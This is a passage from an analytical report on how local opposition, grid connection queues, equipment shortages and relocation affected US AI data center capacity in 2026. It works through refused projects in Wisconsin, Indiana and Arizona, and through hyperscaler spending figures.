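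If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus will be about two years late. Its planned 1.75 GW almost equals the middle estimate of the capacity permanently lost to cancellations in nine months. The campus's capacity would have arrived in stages, and local opposition accounts for only part of the delay. Even so, delaying one project at an advanced stage can reduce the computing power available in 2027 and 2028 more than losing dozens of speculative projects.

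### Campuses that train leading AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models need very large campuses, so losing one would matter more than its share of national capacity suggests. Local opposition is not known to have stopped such a campus after construction began. In November 2026, the three largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked were all operating and still growing. They were the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of server power; xAI's Colossus 2, with 946; and OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824.

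*OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) found active construction in April at all seven US sites in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, which includes Project Jupiter. Only Abilene was operating then, with 0.3 GW of capacity. By November, Abilene's capacity had more than doubled.

Epoch AI's list could miss losses before construction, because it includes a planned data center only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. If a council refused a site that an AI company had chosen for training, the site would never appear on the list, and the company might never reveal its interest. Most cancellations come before construction, so that is when a loss would be most likely. A company that lost such a site might have to accept a smaller one or wait longer, even if it eventually built the same total capacity.

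Plans for the next few years suggest that AI companies are still finding places to build. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the current capacity of New Carlisle. Opposition in Greenleaf and Superior, also in Wisconsin, has not prevented work on Fairwater, one of the largest AI campuses in the world.

### What the hyperscalers spent in 2026

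The largest technology companies raised their spending plans for most of the year, which suggests that refusals were not seriously limiting them. In May, Moody's forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave would spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. By October, Heatmap News cited a figure of more than $800 billion for the largest technology companies in 2026.

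Actual spending is keeping up with those forecasts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. That brought their total for the year to over $515 billion. Their combined spending plans for 2026 grew from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) found strong demand for AI and enormous spending in the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

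Lichtenberg put blocked projects at 8% to 20% of a single year of this spending. The percentages match Data Center Watch's totals of $64 billion and $156 billion divided by Moody's $785 billion, so they have the same problems as other comparisons between announced values and a single year's spending.

The companies are buying so many chips that they probably expect to have somewhere to put them. But their high spending does not prove that sites are easy to find, because they build in many countries and can put new chips in data centers they already have. Rising memory prices also increase spending without adding capacity.

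Microsoft was the only one of the four companies to lower its 2026 spending plans between July and October, cutting them by $5 billion to $170 billion. It blamed delayed "third party capacity deliveries", meaning data centers that other firms build for it, rather than local opposition. At Epoch AI's full cost per gigawatt, $5 billion pays for only about 0.1 GW, and Microsoft may spend the money later.

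In its explanation, Microsoft did not say why those deliveries were late. A supplier might have failed to get zoning approval, or it might have had approval but still been waiting for a transformer. Such delays matter particularly to the three largest hyperscalers, which have $379 billion in leases that have not yet begun.

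## Whether power and equipment would have delayed the projects anyway

A zoning dispute delays a data center's opening only if everything else, including power and chips, is ready before the delayed building. A nine-month dispute can therefore delay the opening by nine months, or not at all if the project would have waited that long for power or equipment anyway.

### How two delays overlap

Suppose a developer applies for rezoning and a grid connection in January 2027. The council would normally take six months to decide. Construction would then take 18 months, the median time from clearing the land to completion according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (August 2026). The building would be ready in January 2029, or in October 2029 if opponents held up the rezoning for nine months. How much that would delay the data center's opening depends on when power is available.

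| Power arrives | Opening without the fight | Opening with the fight | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | January 2029 | October 2029 | Nine months |
| July 2029 | July 2029 | October 2029 | Three months |
| January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 | None |
| Three years after rezoning | July 2030 | April 2031 | Nine months |

If power arrives in January 2030, the developer has a year to spare, and only a longer fight would change the opening date. If power is available by January 2028, the developer has no time to spare. In the last row, the utility starts its three years of work only after the rezoning, so each month of the fight delays the opening by a month, even though power takes much longer than zoning.

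An outright refusal can cause a longer delay when power is scarce. If the project was due to get power in January 2030, but the council rejects it in April 2028 and the developer then applies for a three-year connection at another site, the data center opens in April 2031, 15 months late. According to the energy news site Latitude Media, developers reduce this risk by announcing several projects at once and finding out which can clear local rules and get power fastest.

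### Sightline Climate's estimate for 2026

The best-known estimate of delays from any cause comes from Sightline Climate, which in February 2026 expected 30–50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year to be late. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) used a database of 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, announced since 2024 and totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Developers were already building about 5 GW of that, but the other 11 GW showed no visible construction, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

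The 30–50% range is a judgement, not a count, since 11 GW is nearly 70% of the 16 GW total. Wang based it on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and developers of another 10% of projects moved their dates with little notice. In a press release, Sightline Climate (2026) describes the late capacity as unlikely to come online before the end of the year, so a project that slips from December to January counts the same as one that slips by three years. Even if half of the 16 GW were late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the nearly 6 GW that Axios reported for 2025.

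Sightline attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists the same causes, but neither source gives the number of projects delayed by each cause. Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition", which refers to cancellations more than late openings. Wang also found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, which suggests that inexperience matters too.

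Sightline's database may understate the role of opposition. It had recorded only nine cancellations by February, while Heatmap Pro counted 25 in the United States in 2025 alone. Sightline's count may be lower partly because it leaves out smaller data centers and those announced before 2024.

The database may also include dates that were never realistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose developer said the first 300 megawatts would open in 2026. Satellite images show no physical progress, and the developer's website has little on it except a contact button. An analyst who accepted the announced date would record those 300 megawatts as delayed, although neither a grid operator nor a neighbour had delayed them.

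### How the year turned out

Sightline has since changed its name to Currence, as its founders, Zou and Taylor, announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) presented the estimate under the new name as a recent outlook. But the number of projects, their capacity and the amount under construction were the same as in February, so the article is not evidence that half of the year's capacity was still behind schedule in July.

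Satellite images give a more independent check. SynMax, which monitors construction from space, thought that about 40% of the US sites due in 2026 might miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites*. The companies denied that they were behind schedule. JLL found that more than half of projects had faced delays in 2025, about twice the share Sightline gave, so the result depends on what an analyst counts as a delay.

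Projects due in 2027 are also behind. Business Report put their US capacity at roughly 37 GW, of which about 20 GW had not reached land clearing by 4 August 2026. A project that started that day and took the median 18 months would open in February 2028. SynMax therefore expected 2027 completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's forecast was higher, but the part of it already well into construction was close to SynMax's figure.

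The final count for 2026 won't be available until the end of the year, but the evidence so far shows both rapid growth and widespread delays. According to Vincent, capacity in CBRE's eight main markets grew by a third in the year to June, to 10.9 GW. Sightline found that developers that had secured power and equipment early were opening data centers quickly. Many projects could run late despite record growth because developers had promised far more than they had ever built in a year.

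### How long power and equipment take

Most published waiting times for grid connections and equipment are much longer than a typical zoning dispute. Nixon's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* quotes JLL's averages for grid connections, and the trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives a figure for the service area of Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia. The equipment figures come from Business Report, Knuhtsen and colleagues, and the trade publication Construction Dive. Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear consists of the switches and breakers that control and protect circuits.

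| What the developer needs | Typical wait in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, main US markets | More than four years | Nixon |
| 100-megawatt connection, Dominion's area | Seven years | Electrical Contractor |
| Grid connection, slowest metropolitan areas | Seven to ten years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | More than three years | Business Report |
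| Medium-voltage switchgear | 40 to more than 60 weeks | Construction Dive |
| Gas turbines | "Multiple years" | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

If a developer must wait four years for power, and rezoning takes six months and construction 18 months, it has two years to spare. Opponents could delay the zoning decision by two years without changing the opening date. On these figures, many of the delays that Data Center Watch records may have cost developers money without reducing computing capacity.

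However, the waits apply to developers that join the queue now. A project that reached a zoning hearing in 2026 may have applied for power in 2022, and its connection could be nearly ready. Speculative requests also lengthen the queue, so the wait may shorten if regulators remove them. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that such requests have begun to slow under a Texas law that requires developers to prove they control the site and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, although the state's halt on new connections lengthens the wait. Federal regulators have ordered six grid operators to show that their rules connect large users quickly while protecting other customers, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*.

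In some places, projects wait longest for power. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) reported that one data center in Santa Clara, California, had waited six years for electricity. Fortune (2025) described finished data centers in the city that could not open because the local utility lacked capacity. The five-month delay that Data Center Watch recorded at another Santa Clara site may have made no difference if the utility could not yet supply that site with power. In an April 2026 survey of 100 senior leaders by the consulting firm KPMG, large power users also reported waiting years for electricity after their buildings were complete.

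Business Report found that about 600 GW of proposed US data centers were still looking for power, while 183 GW had signed agreements with utilities. If no project belongs to both groups, 23% of this capacity has an agreement. That is a little below the 30% chance of completion used in the middle estimate of the net loss, though an agreement does not guarantee that a project will open. Projects without an agreement would probably be waiting for power during a zoning fight anyway, so opposition is more likely to delay projects that already have one.

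Shortages can also discourage developers from proposing projects. US developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Researchers at Wood Mackenzie linked the slowdown to limits on the grid, Munis (2026) reported. BloombergNEF's count for the first half of 2026 shows that the slowdown did not last.

### Chips, workers and money

Problems with chips can delay a data center's construction, and the chips themselves can also fail to arrive. At a campus in Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific had to redesign equipment after problems with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It had planned to start delivering capacity at its sites to the cloud company CoreWeave by mid-2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw from satellite images that it would also miss a later target of 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. Core Scientific also cited permits, weather and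 construction problems.

By the middle of 2026, sites with power seemed scarcer than chips, at least in established markets. Vincent reported that tenants had leased 80% of the capacity under construction in CBRE's main markets, leaving less than 1.5 GW, or about six months of demand. Tenants that lease so early presumably expect to have chips. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* argues that the coming surplus will be in chips, because they lose value while they have nowhere to run. But Moody's was still warning of chip shortages in May.

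A shortage of workers affects even projects with permits and power. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the shortage at 439,000 people across the whole construction industry, of which data centers are a small part. Knuhtsen and colleagues found companies in Abilene, Texas, paying inflated wages and housing workers on site. Developers can reduce the problem by ordering prefabricated sections, which need less skilled labor to assemble. According to Construction Dive, contractors prefer projects with secure power because they do not want crews to sit idle.

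Finance has been easier to find, although not for every project. Vincent reported that companies raised about $27.8 billion in the first half of 2026 through 12 issues of high-yield bonds, which pay more because they carry more risk. The contested campus in Saline, Michigan, secured $16 billion in construction financing. But Oracle and OpenAI abandoned a planned expansion of their Abilene campus, which Sightline Climate attributed to financing terms, changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts and a winter outage that had damaged the cooling system. An opponent of the expansion could have claimed a victory without having influenced the decision.

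A shortage of chips or equipment also affects the country's total capacity differently from a shortage of power at one site, because suppliers can send a transformer to another project but a utility cannot easily move a substation. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that when a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives that buyer's place to the next in a queue three to four years long. If transformers limit how much the country can build, blocking one project may change where capacity opens without reducing the total.

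### Attempts to separate the causes

Knuhtsen and colleagues come closest to sorting delays by cause. They describe speculative projects with unrealistic dates, serious projects with optimistic construction schedules, and well-funded projects held up by permits and local opposition. But they do not say how much capacity falls into each group. They also treat permits and opposition together, although a permit can be late when nobody objects. Exponent raised a similar problem with Data Center Watch's first report, noting that permitting or regulatory changes had delayed many of the listed projects.

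People in the industry have instead ranked the causes of delay. In Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026), a CBRE analyst named power and electrical equipment as the main driver of construction delays. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* similarly called grid queues "the main reason" that viable AI campuses were missing their dates. However, Vincent reported that by the middle of the year CBRE considered community engagement a constraint "on par with power procurement". These judgements may describe different stages, since local opposition affects which projects begin and equipment affects how quickly they finish.

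Surveys have not settled whether power and equipment would have delayed the projects anyway. When KPMG asked what delays power delivery, utilities mostly blamed their supply chains, but they are unlikely to see many projects that fail at a zoning hearing. Nixon's poll asked who was most responsible for closing the gap between demand and grid capacity. Government and regulators came first with 37%, but only 27 people voted.

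None of these sources measures how many months opposition adds after accounting for other causes of delay. A study that did so would need the dates on which each project could have had its permits, power, equipment and tenant. Researchers could then compare opposed and unopposed projects that had applied to the same utility at about the same time. SemiAnalysis, which follows permits, equipment and construction site by site, probably has much of the necessary data, but it sells its detailed findings to clients.

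Brennan Church, who directs engineering and construction at the developer Hut 8, told Construction Dive that projects usually break down "on power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three", which is a good reason to distrust any list that gives each project a single cause.

### When a power delay begins with opposition

Local campaigns against power lines, substations and gas plants can delay a data center's power supply. If neighbours delay a transmission line by two years, the developer will be waiting for power because of local opposition. The overlap argument counts the two as separate causes of delay.

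The gas supply for Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Oracle's partners had contracted for a new pipeline to enter service by 15 August 2026. In March, the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protested because the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route, and environmental groups asked to join the case. The pipeline company missed a 13 May deadline to resolve the problem. Two days later, the commission opened a full review, which made the August date impossible.

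The pipeline would have needed permission to cross state land and approval from the preservation office even if no resident had objected. Opponents may have made the agencies more cautious, but the filings cited by Knuhtsen and colleagues do not show how much. The original plan might also have been late because buyers faced waits of several years for gas turbines. One application listed 34 turbines of two makes "depending on availability for purchase". An analyst could reasonably attribute the delay to power, permits or opposition, and the choice would affect how much local resistance appears to matter.

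Grid constraints also contribute to public opposition, through electricity bills. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, wrote that developers were struggling to connect with the grid and, "not unrelatedly", with people. Adding grid capacity might therefore reduce opposition as well as shorten the queue for connections, but only if other customers do not have to pay for it.

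### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the queue by building its own power plant, usually with gas turbines or fuel cells. Sites that rely on their own power, or combine it with a grid connection, make up less than 10% of the projects in Sightline's database but nearly half of the announced capacity, because a few proposals are very large, including a 7 GW project in New Mexico by New Era Energy & Digital. Latitude Media reported that 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to use only on-site power. Wang said that building a power plant on site was "still economically and operationally challenging at scale".

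Developers that build on-site power wait for equipment instead of a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that buyers now commonly pay 10–15% of the equipment's price in advance to keep their place in the queue, which favours companies with plenty of capital. Some grid operators also encourage on-site power. PJM, which runs the largest US wholesale power market, announced in January that it would speed up connections for data centers that bring their own generation, according to S&P Global.

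A power plant also gives neighbours something new to oppose. It may need an air permit, and the permit process for Project Jupiter in New Mexico drew thousands of comments. The state's environment department found that one of the project's two proposed plants could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The developer had asked for a limit of about 249 tons, just below the 250-ton threshold for stricter rules. In Virginia, environmental groups want to restrict on-site fossil-fuel generators, according to S&P Global, so a developer that avoids the grid may still face the same opponents.

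A zoning fight also causes more delay when the developer can get power sooner. In the example of a grid connection due in January 2030, a nine-month fight did not delay the opening. If the developer instead had its own power plant ready by January 2029, the data center could open then, but the fight would push the opening back nine months to October 2029, still three months earlier than with grid power.

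As waits for transformers and turbines shorten, developers will also have less time to resolve local disputes before those disputes delay an opening. Hitachi Energy expects to open a new factory in South Boston, Virginia, in 2028. Other manufacturers are expanding too, although Knuhtsen and colleagues say expansion can take two to three years.

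## Where developers go instead

The estimated net loss depends heavily on the share of refused capacity that developers build elsewhere, which was assumed to be between 20% and 80%. Commentators often say that blocked projects "relocate", but they use the word to mean several different things.

A project counts as moved when its developer takes the same plan, at about the same size and for the same customer, to a new site. Proving a move requires a named new site and some sign that the developer chose it after the project was refused at the first one. Tract's second proposal near Phoenix in 2024 meets that test.

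A company that builds elsewhere after a project is refused may not be replacing that project. Google and Microsoft plan many campuses at once and may have meant to build both. The later campus makes up for the refused one only if the refusal led the company to build it larger or sooner, so an analyst needs to know the company's plans from before and after the refusal.

New proposals can also shift from one region to another. Market reports can show this if they count megawatts by region over several years. To show that opposition caused the shift, researchers would have to compare places with similar power, land and taxes but different levels of opposition.

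### Five refused projects

| Project | Land | How it lost approval | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | 290 acres | City council refused annexation, August 2025 | Kept the site and began construction |
| Google, Franklin Township, Indianapolis | 468 acres | Google withdrew before a council vote, 22 September 2025 | Named no new site; went on with a campus already planned nearby |
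| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin | 244 acres | Microsoft withdrew, October 2025 | Named no new site; later enlarged its plans for a neighbouring campus |
| Cloverleaf, Greenleaf, Wisconsin | 500 acres | Cloverleaf withdrew, January 2026 | Named no new site |
| QTS, DeForest, Wisconsin | 1,600 acres | Village called the plan "not feasible", 27 January 2026 | Named no new site |

Project Blue is going ahead on its original site. The land lies outside Tucson's city limits, so when the city council refused to annex it, the developer, Beale Infrastructure, lost the prospect of city water but could still build under county rules. The project now has its own wells and state permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, according to Kunichoff (2026) in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*. Beale says it could complete the first phase by the end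 of 2028. Opponents are still fighting the project, and Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a recycling firm stopped supplying water to the construction crews in July after a public backlash.

Google's case looks most like a developer relocating a project. A majority of the Indianapolis council opposed its plan to rezone farmland in Franklin Township, Mirror Indy (2025) reported, and Google withdrew on the night of the vote. WIBC's *Rezoning Proposal Passes Morgan County Plan Commission* noted that the lawyer who had represented Google there spoke a week later at a rezoning meeting in rural Morgan County, southwest of the city, where an unnamed company wanted more land for a data center near Monrovia. The county commissioners approved another 158 acres on 6 October, and Google confirmed later that month that it was the developer.

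But Morgan County had already rezoned about 391 acres for the Monrovia campus in February 2025, seven months before Google gave up the Indianapolis site. The commissioners could not say whose project it was because they had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Indiana Public Media's *After months of mystery, Google confirmed as data center developer* (2025). The 158-acre addition is about a third the size of the land Google lost, and it was probably also in preparation before the withdrawal, since a week is very little time to draft a rezoning request and give notice of a hearing.

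The Monrovia campus will be very large. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists one of the six planned buildings at 200 megawatts, which suggests about 1.2 GW in all. *The billion-dollar neighbor coming to Morgan County* (Indiana Daily Student, 2026) reports that the campus substation could supply 9.46 million megawatts a year at 90% of capacity. The unit must be megawatt-hours, in which case the capacity is also 1.2 GW. But if Google always meant to build at both sites, none of this capacity replaces the Franklin Township project.

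Microsoft left Caledonia after residents objected, but Tom's Hardware reported that it still seemed to be looking for a site in the same part of southeast Wisconsin. *Kenosha Residents Seek Pause On Microsoft Data Center Plan* (Casey, 2026) reports that the company had announced by early 2025 that it had bought a site of about 240 acres there, in Kenosha, so that purchase cannot have been a response to what happened in Caledonia.

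Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, next to Caledonia, is a better candidate for a replacement. In January 2026 the village board approved a site plan for nine more data centers there, with just over 5.2 million square feet of space. Casey (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* that village planners backed a revised plan in October, with seven larger buildings and more than 5.8 million square feet. Microsoft said the changes would let it use the new capacity sooner. The 11% increase in floor space is the closest to a documented replacement in the five cases, although Microsoft did not link it to Caledonia.

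Cloverleaf's withdrawal is harder to trace because the company prepares land for others to build on. It had offered Greenleaf landowners between $50,000 and $120,000 an acre, or $25 million to $60 million for the whole site, according to *Cloverleaf* in the industry directory Baxtel. It also gave up on Carlton, a town in nearby Kewaunee County (PBS Wisconsin, 2026). Cloverleaf is still working on a large campus in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, but WPR's *Large data center may be coming to Port Washington* described that plan a year before the Greenleaf withdrawal. The company that would have used the Greenleaf site may have found another without anyone noticing the connection.

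QTS proposed to spend $12 billion in DeForest, a suburb of Madison. It first planned five buildings on about 650 acres, and asked the village to annex 1,600 acres to leave room for more. When the village turned it down, QTS said it would keep funding a $1.5 million research partnership with the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the university's Nelson Institute, but QTS named no other site. An automated news summary, Particle.news' *QTS Ends $12 Billion DeForest Data Center Bid*, reported that the utility Alliant Energy would help QTS evaluate other locations in Wisconsin and Iowa, which suggests QTS was still looking for a site, though it is unclear whether it found one.

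Two less publicized Wisconsin plans ended with even less indication of where the developers went next. Out-of-state developers proposed a campus of up to $2 billion on 500 acres in rural Grant County, then stopped answering the county's economic development director as opposition grew, according to Wisconsin Watch's *A $2 billion proposal, then silence* (2026). Kertscher (2026) reported in *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped* that a company dropped a $10 billion plan in Columbia County after the town chair insisted on a public process.

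By the strict test, developers moved none of the five projects to a new site. Google and Microsoft could withstand a refusal because they already had land nearby. There is no evidence that Cloverleaf or QTS had other land nearby in Wisconsin, although both work elsewhere. Five well-known cases are not enough to revise the 50% replacement rate in the middle estimate of the net loss, but they are a reason not to count every later campus as a replacement.

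Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides real replacements. *Companies Seek to Hide Indiana Data Center Details with NDAs* (Benson, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies conceal their plans from the Indiana public. If Google had first approached Morgan County in October 2025 under another name and with a different lawyer, outsiders might have counted Franklin Township as a loss with no replacement.

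### Where new data centers went in 2026

Developers are shifting away from established markets. According to JLL, about 51 GW of the capacity under construction in mid-2026 was in newer markets.

Local opposition cannot explain most of that shift, because developers chose many of those sites before opposition was widespread. Uptime Intelligence cites Heatmap's count of only two projects canceled after local opposition in 2023 and six in 2024. Developers looking for land in those years had more reason to worry about the queue for power in Northern Virginia than about opposition in rural counties.

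More recent proposals date from the end of 2026. SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, in southeastern Arizona (Migoya, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*, 2026). Amazon has started work on a campus in northwestern Indiana (Inside INdiana Business, *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus*, 2026). Google announced a Georgia campus in *We’re announcing new energy, infrastructure, and community investments in Columbia County, Georgia* (2026), and Baxtel's *Google* lists several more of the company's commitments.

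| Place | Company | Announced size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochise County, Arizona | SpaceX | $50 billion | Proposed; hearing on 9 December |
| Lea County, New Mexico | Google | Up to $130 billion in county bonds | County approved the bonds on 19 November |
| Laramie County, Wyoming | Google | $17 billion, with a 702-megawatt power agreement | Announced 5 November |
| Columbia County, Georgia | Google | $17 billion | Announced 2 December |
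| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf, for Anthropic | 20-year lease worth about $19 billion | Google is backing the debt |
| Jasper County, Indiana | Amazon | $7 billion on 304 acres | Construction began in November |
| Fort Wayne, Indiana | Google | 863 megawatts of server power | Under construction, due in 2028 |

The two $130 billion figures measure different things. One is the upper limit on a county's bonds, which New Mexico counties issue mainly so that a company can avoid property tax for some years. The other is Heatmap Pro's total for third-quarter cancellations. The amounts match by coincidence, and the county has not replaced all the investment lost that quarter.

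Most of these places are rural, and power or taxes could explain several of the choices even if opposition played no part. In Wyoming, a utility had disclosed a 20-year agreement to supply the campus before Google said how much the campus would cost. The New Mexico project depends on a tax arrangement. The Midwest attracts developers partly because its risk of natural disasters is relatively low, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025).

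The best regional evidence that developers avoid opposition comes from Heatmap Pro's 2025 data, summarised in CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Most of that year's cancellations were in states served by the PJM grid, such as Virginia and Indiana, while Texas had none despite its very large number of proposals. Developers may have chosen Texas to avoid opposition, but they may also have wanted cheap land and a quicker grid connection. Texas was also not free of opposition by early 2026, when San Marcos rejected a campus for the second time.

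#### Former industrial sites

Some developers look for land that industry has already used. In Casa Grande, between Phoenix and Tucson, a company wants to turn the derelict PhoenixMart into a technology park with a data center (Hadley, 2026, *Abandoned site in Casa Grande could be turned into a data center*). Microsoft's first Mount Pleasant data center stands on land once intended for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. At Homer City, Pennsylvania, the owners of a closed coal plant announced plans in 2025 to build about 4.5 GW of gas generation there for data centers. Old power-plant sites attract developers mainly because they already have transmission lines.

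They can also be easier to get approved. Harmol Samra, who runs the developer Host Digital, bought a bitcoin-mining site in Tulsa, Oklahoma, to convert it into a data center. The city then adopted a moratorium, but Samra told Heatmap in *The Developer that Builds Local Support with ‘Right-sized’ Data Centers* (2026) that the council voted 9–0 to exempt the project after the company explained that it was refitting the site and would add little new demand for power.

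Host Digital builds data centers of 20 to 100 megawatts, so matching Monrovia's capacity would take between 12 and 60 of them. The number of old industrial sites with enough spare power is limited. Uptime Intelligence also found that campaigners rarely distinguish between types of data center, and that smaller ones built for ordinary business computing often meet the same resistance as AI campuses.

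#### Federal land and other countries

Developers can avoid some local refusals by building on federal land, where counties have less control. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department emphasised the sites' existing energy infrastructure and the chance to add new power plants quickly, so it is again hard to attribute the choice to local opposition.

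Most of the best-known commitments abroad also predate the 2026 wave of moratoriums. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Bell Canada announced plans for up to 500 megawatts in British Columbia. OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt project in northern Norway that July, and Google announced a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, India, in October. The Gulf has capital and energy, Norway and British Columbia have hydropower, and India has a very large number of users. These would be good reasons to build there even without local opposition in the United States.

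Baxtel lists a Google plan to spend $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, which follows a $2 billion commitment from 2024. At Epoch AI's full cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the $15 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. If American refusals did push some of that spending overseas, Google would still have the computing capacity, but it would be outside the United States. The size of the net loss therefore depends on whether an analyst measures the company's capacity or the country's.

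### What makes moving difficult

Distance matters less for AI than for many other uses of a data center. Light takes about one millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a message from New York to Cheyenne and back needs at least 26 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice that delay, and a company training a model has no distant user waiting. But banks and cloud services often keep identical copies of data in several buildings, which have to be close together for the copies to stay synchronized. A developer of that kind of data center cannot easily build in Wyoming instead of Northern Virginia. Even a remote AI campus needs high-capacity fibre, which may have to be laid.

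Power usually takes longer to replace than land. Google is well funded and has the support of local officials for its Monrovia campus, but state regulators did not approve its power contract until 20 months after the first rezoning. Morgan County approved that rezoning in February 2025, and preliminary construction began that November, according to WRTV's *Construction intensifies on Google's Morgan County data center site*. Regulators approved the power contract in October 2026, and Google expects the first buildings in 2028.

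If Google had rezoned a new site in October 2025, just after it lost Franklin Township, then at Monrovia's pace it would get a power contract in about June 2027 and have a working data center between September 2028 and August 2029. The actual wait would be longer, because Google would first have had to find land and negotiate with its owners. A company that already has a second site under way avoids most of this wait, which is one advantage hyperscalers have over smaller developers.

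A power contract also ties the company to the site. Google's agreement with the utility AES Indiana runs for at least 15 years and requires Google to pay for all the new infrastructure the campus needs. The whole plan costs $737 million, according to *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (Cassel, 2026). However, a consumer group fears that other customers could end up paying for $74 million of transmission upgrades. A developer with such a contract could lose far more from a late refusal than Cloverleaf or QTS did.

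Those two companies had built nothing, so they lost mostly time. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that QTS had worked with DeForest's staff for at least seven months before the public heard of the plan in October 2025. The village rejected it three months later. If QTS needs another ten months of talks at its next site, the rejection will have set it back nearly two years, unless it was already talking to other places.

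#### Opposition at the next site

Developers who go to a neighbouring town often find that residents there have followed the first dispute. In southern Arizona, Kunichoff found that the argument over Project Blue had spread during 2026 to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County. Near Sahuarita, a developer has proposed Project Gravel, which would put eight buildings on 160 acres (Cree, 2026, *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita*). *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026) reports that the company's proposed campus would be the largest data center in the state. The project already faces questions about power, water and its effects on the community.

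Microsoft has met a similar response in Kenosha, eight miles from Mount Pleasant. A group called Kenoshans Unite Against Microsoft Data Center wants the city to adopt a moratorium, and residents cite concerns about noise, energy and water. People living near the Mount Pleasant campus sued Microsoft over noise in July 2026, a month after the first data center there opened. Sage Holloway, a member of the Kenosha group, conceded that stopping the project altogether would be difficult and thought a pause was more realistic.

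Developers have considerably fewer Indiana counties to choose from than when Google left Franklin Township. At the time, Google could have filed a new request there within months, according to WFYI's *Tech giants are rushing to build data centers in Indiana*, and two Indianapolis councillors told Mirror Indy they would consider a data center in their own districts. In August 2026, planning commissioners approved a temporary ban covering Marion County, which includes Franklin Township and those districts. Cassel (2026) found in *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* that more than half of the state's 92 counties now have some restriction.

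Developers can still build in some of the counties with restrictions. Some of the rules only limit where in a county a data center can go, and Marion County exempted three projects it had already approved. Amazon and Google are meanwhile building in Jasper County, Fort Wayne and Monrovia. The restrictions mainly affect developers who have yet to secure a site, and they make sites with existing approval more valuable. Any resulting loss of capacity would therefore appear late in the decade.

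Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its one-year moratorium on 16 June 2026, after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch. If Google had given up on Hermantown that summer, it could not have moved the project to Superior, the nearest city in the next state, until at least June 2027, though it may never have considered building there.

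Opposition may also keep developers out of much larger areas. In an article cited in Data Center Watch's briefing, the energy news service E&E News reported that developers were thinking twice about Florida amid "stark opposition". If they stay away, Florida's low count of cancellations could be mistaken for a sign of little opposition. A developer deterred from Florida can still try Georgia, so the effect on national capacity depends on how many states develop the same reputation.

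Developers who go abroad may also face opposition. TechSpot reported that Data Center Watch began covering opposition in Europe, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere in 2026 and found campaigns over project approval, power and water, as in the United States. Vila said the United States had generally been ahead but that "the phenomenon is increasingly becoming global". The existence of these campaigns does not show how many projects they stop. But Amsterdam banned new data centers in 2025, and a developer with customers there would face the same problem of distance, power and time as one refused in Indianapolis.

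## Whether whole states are closing to new data centers

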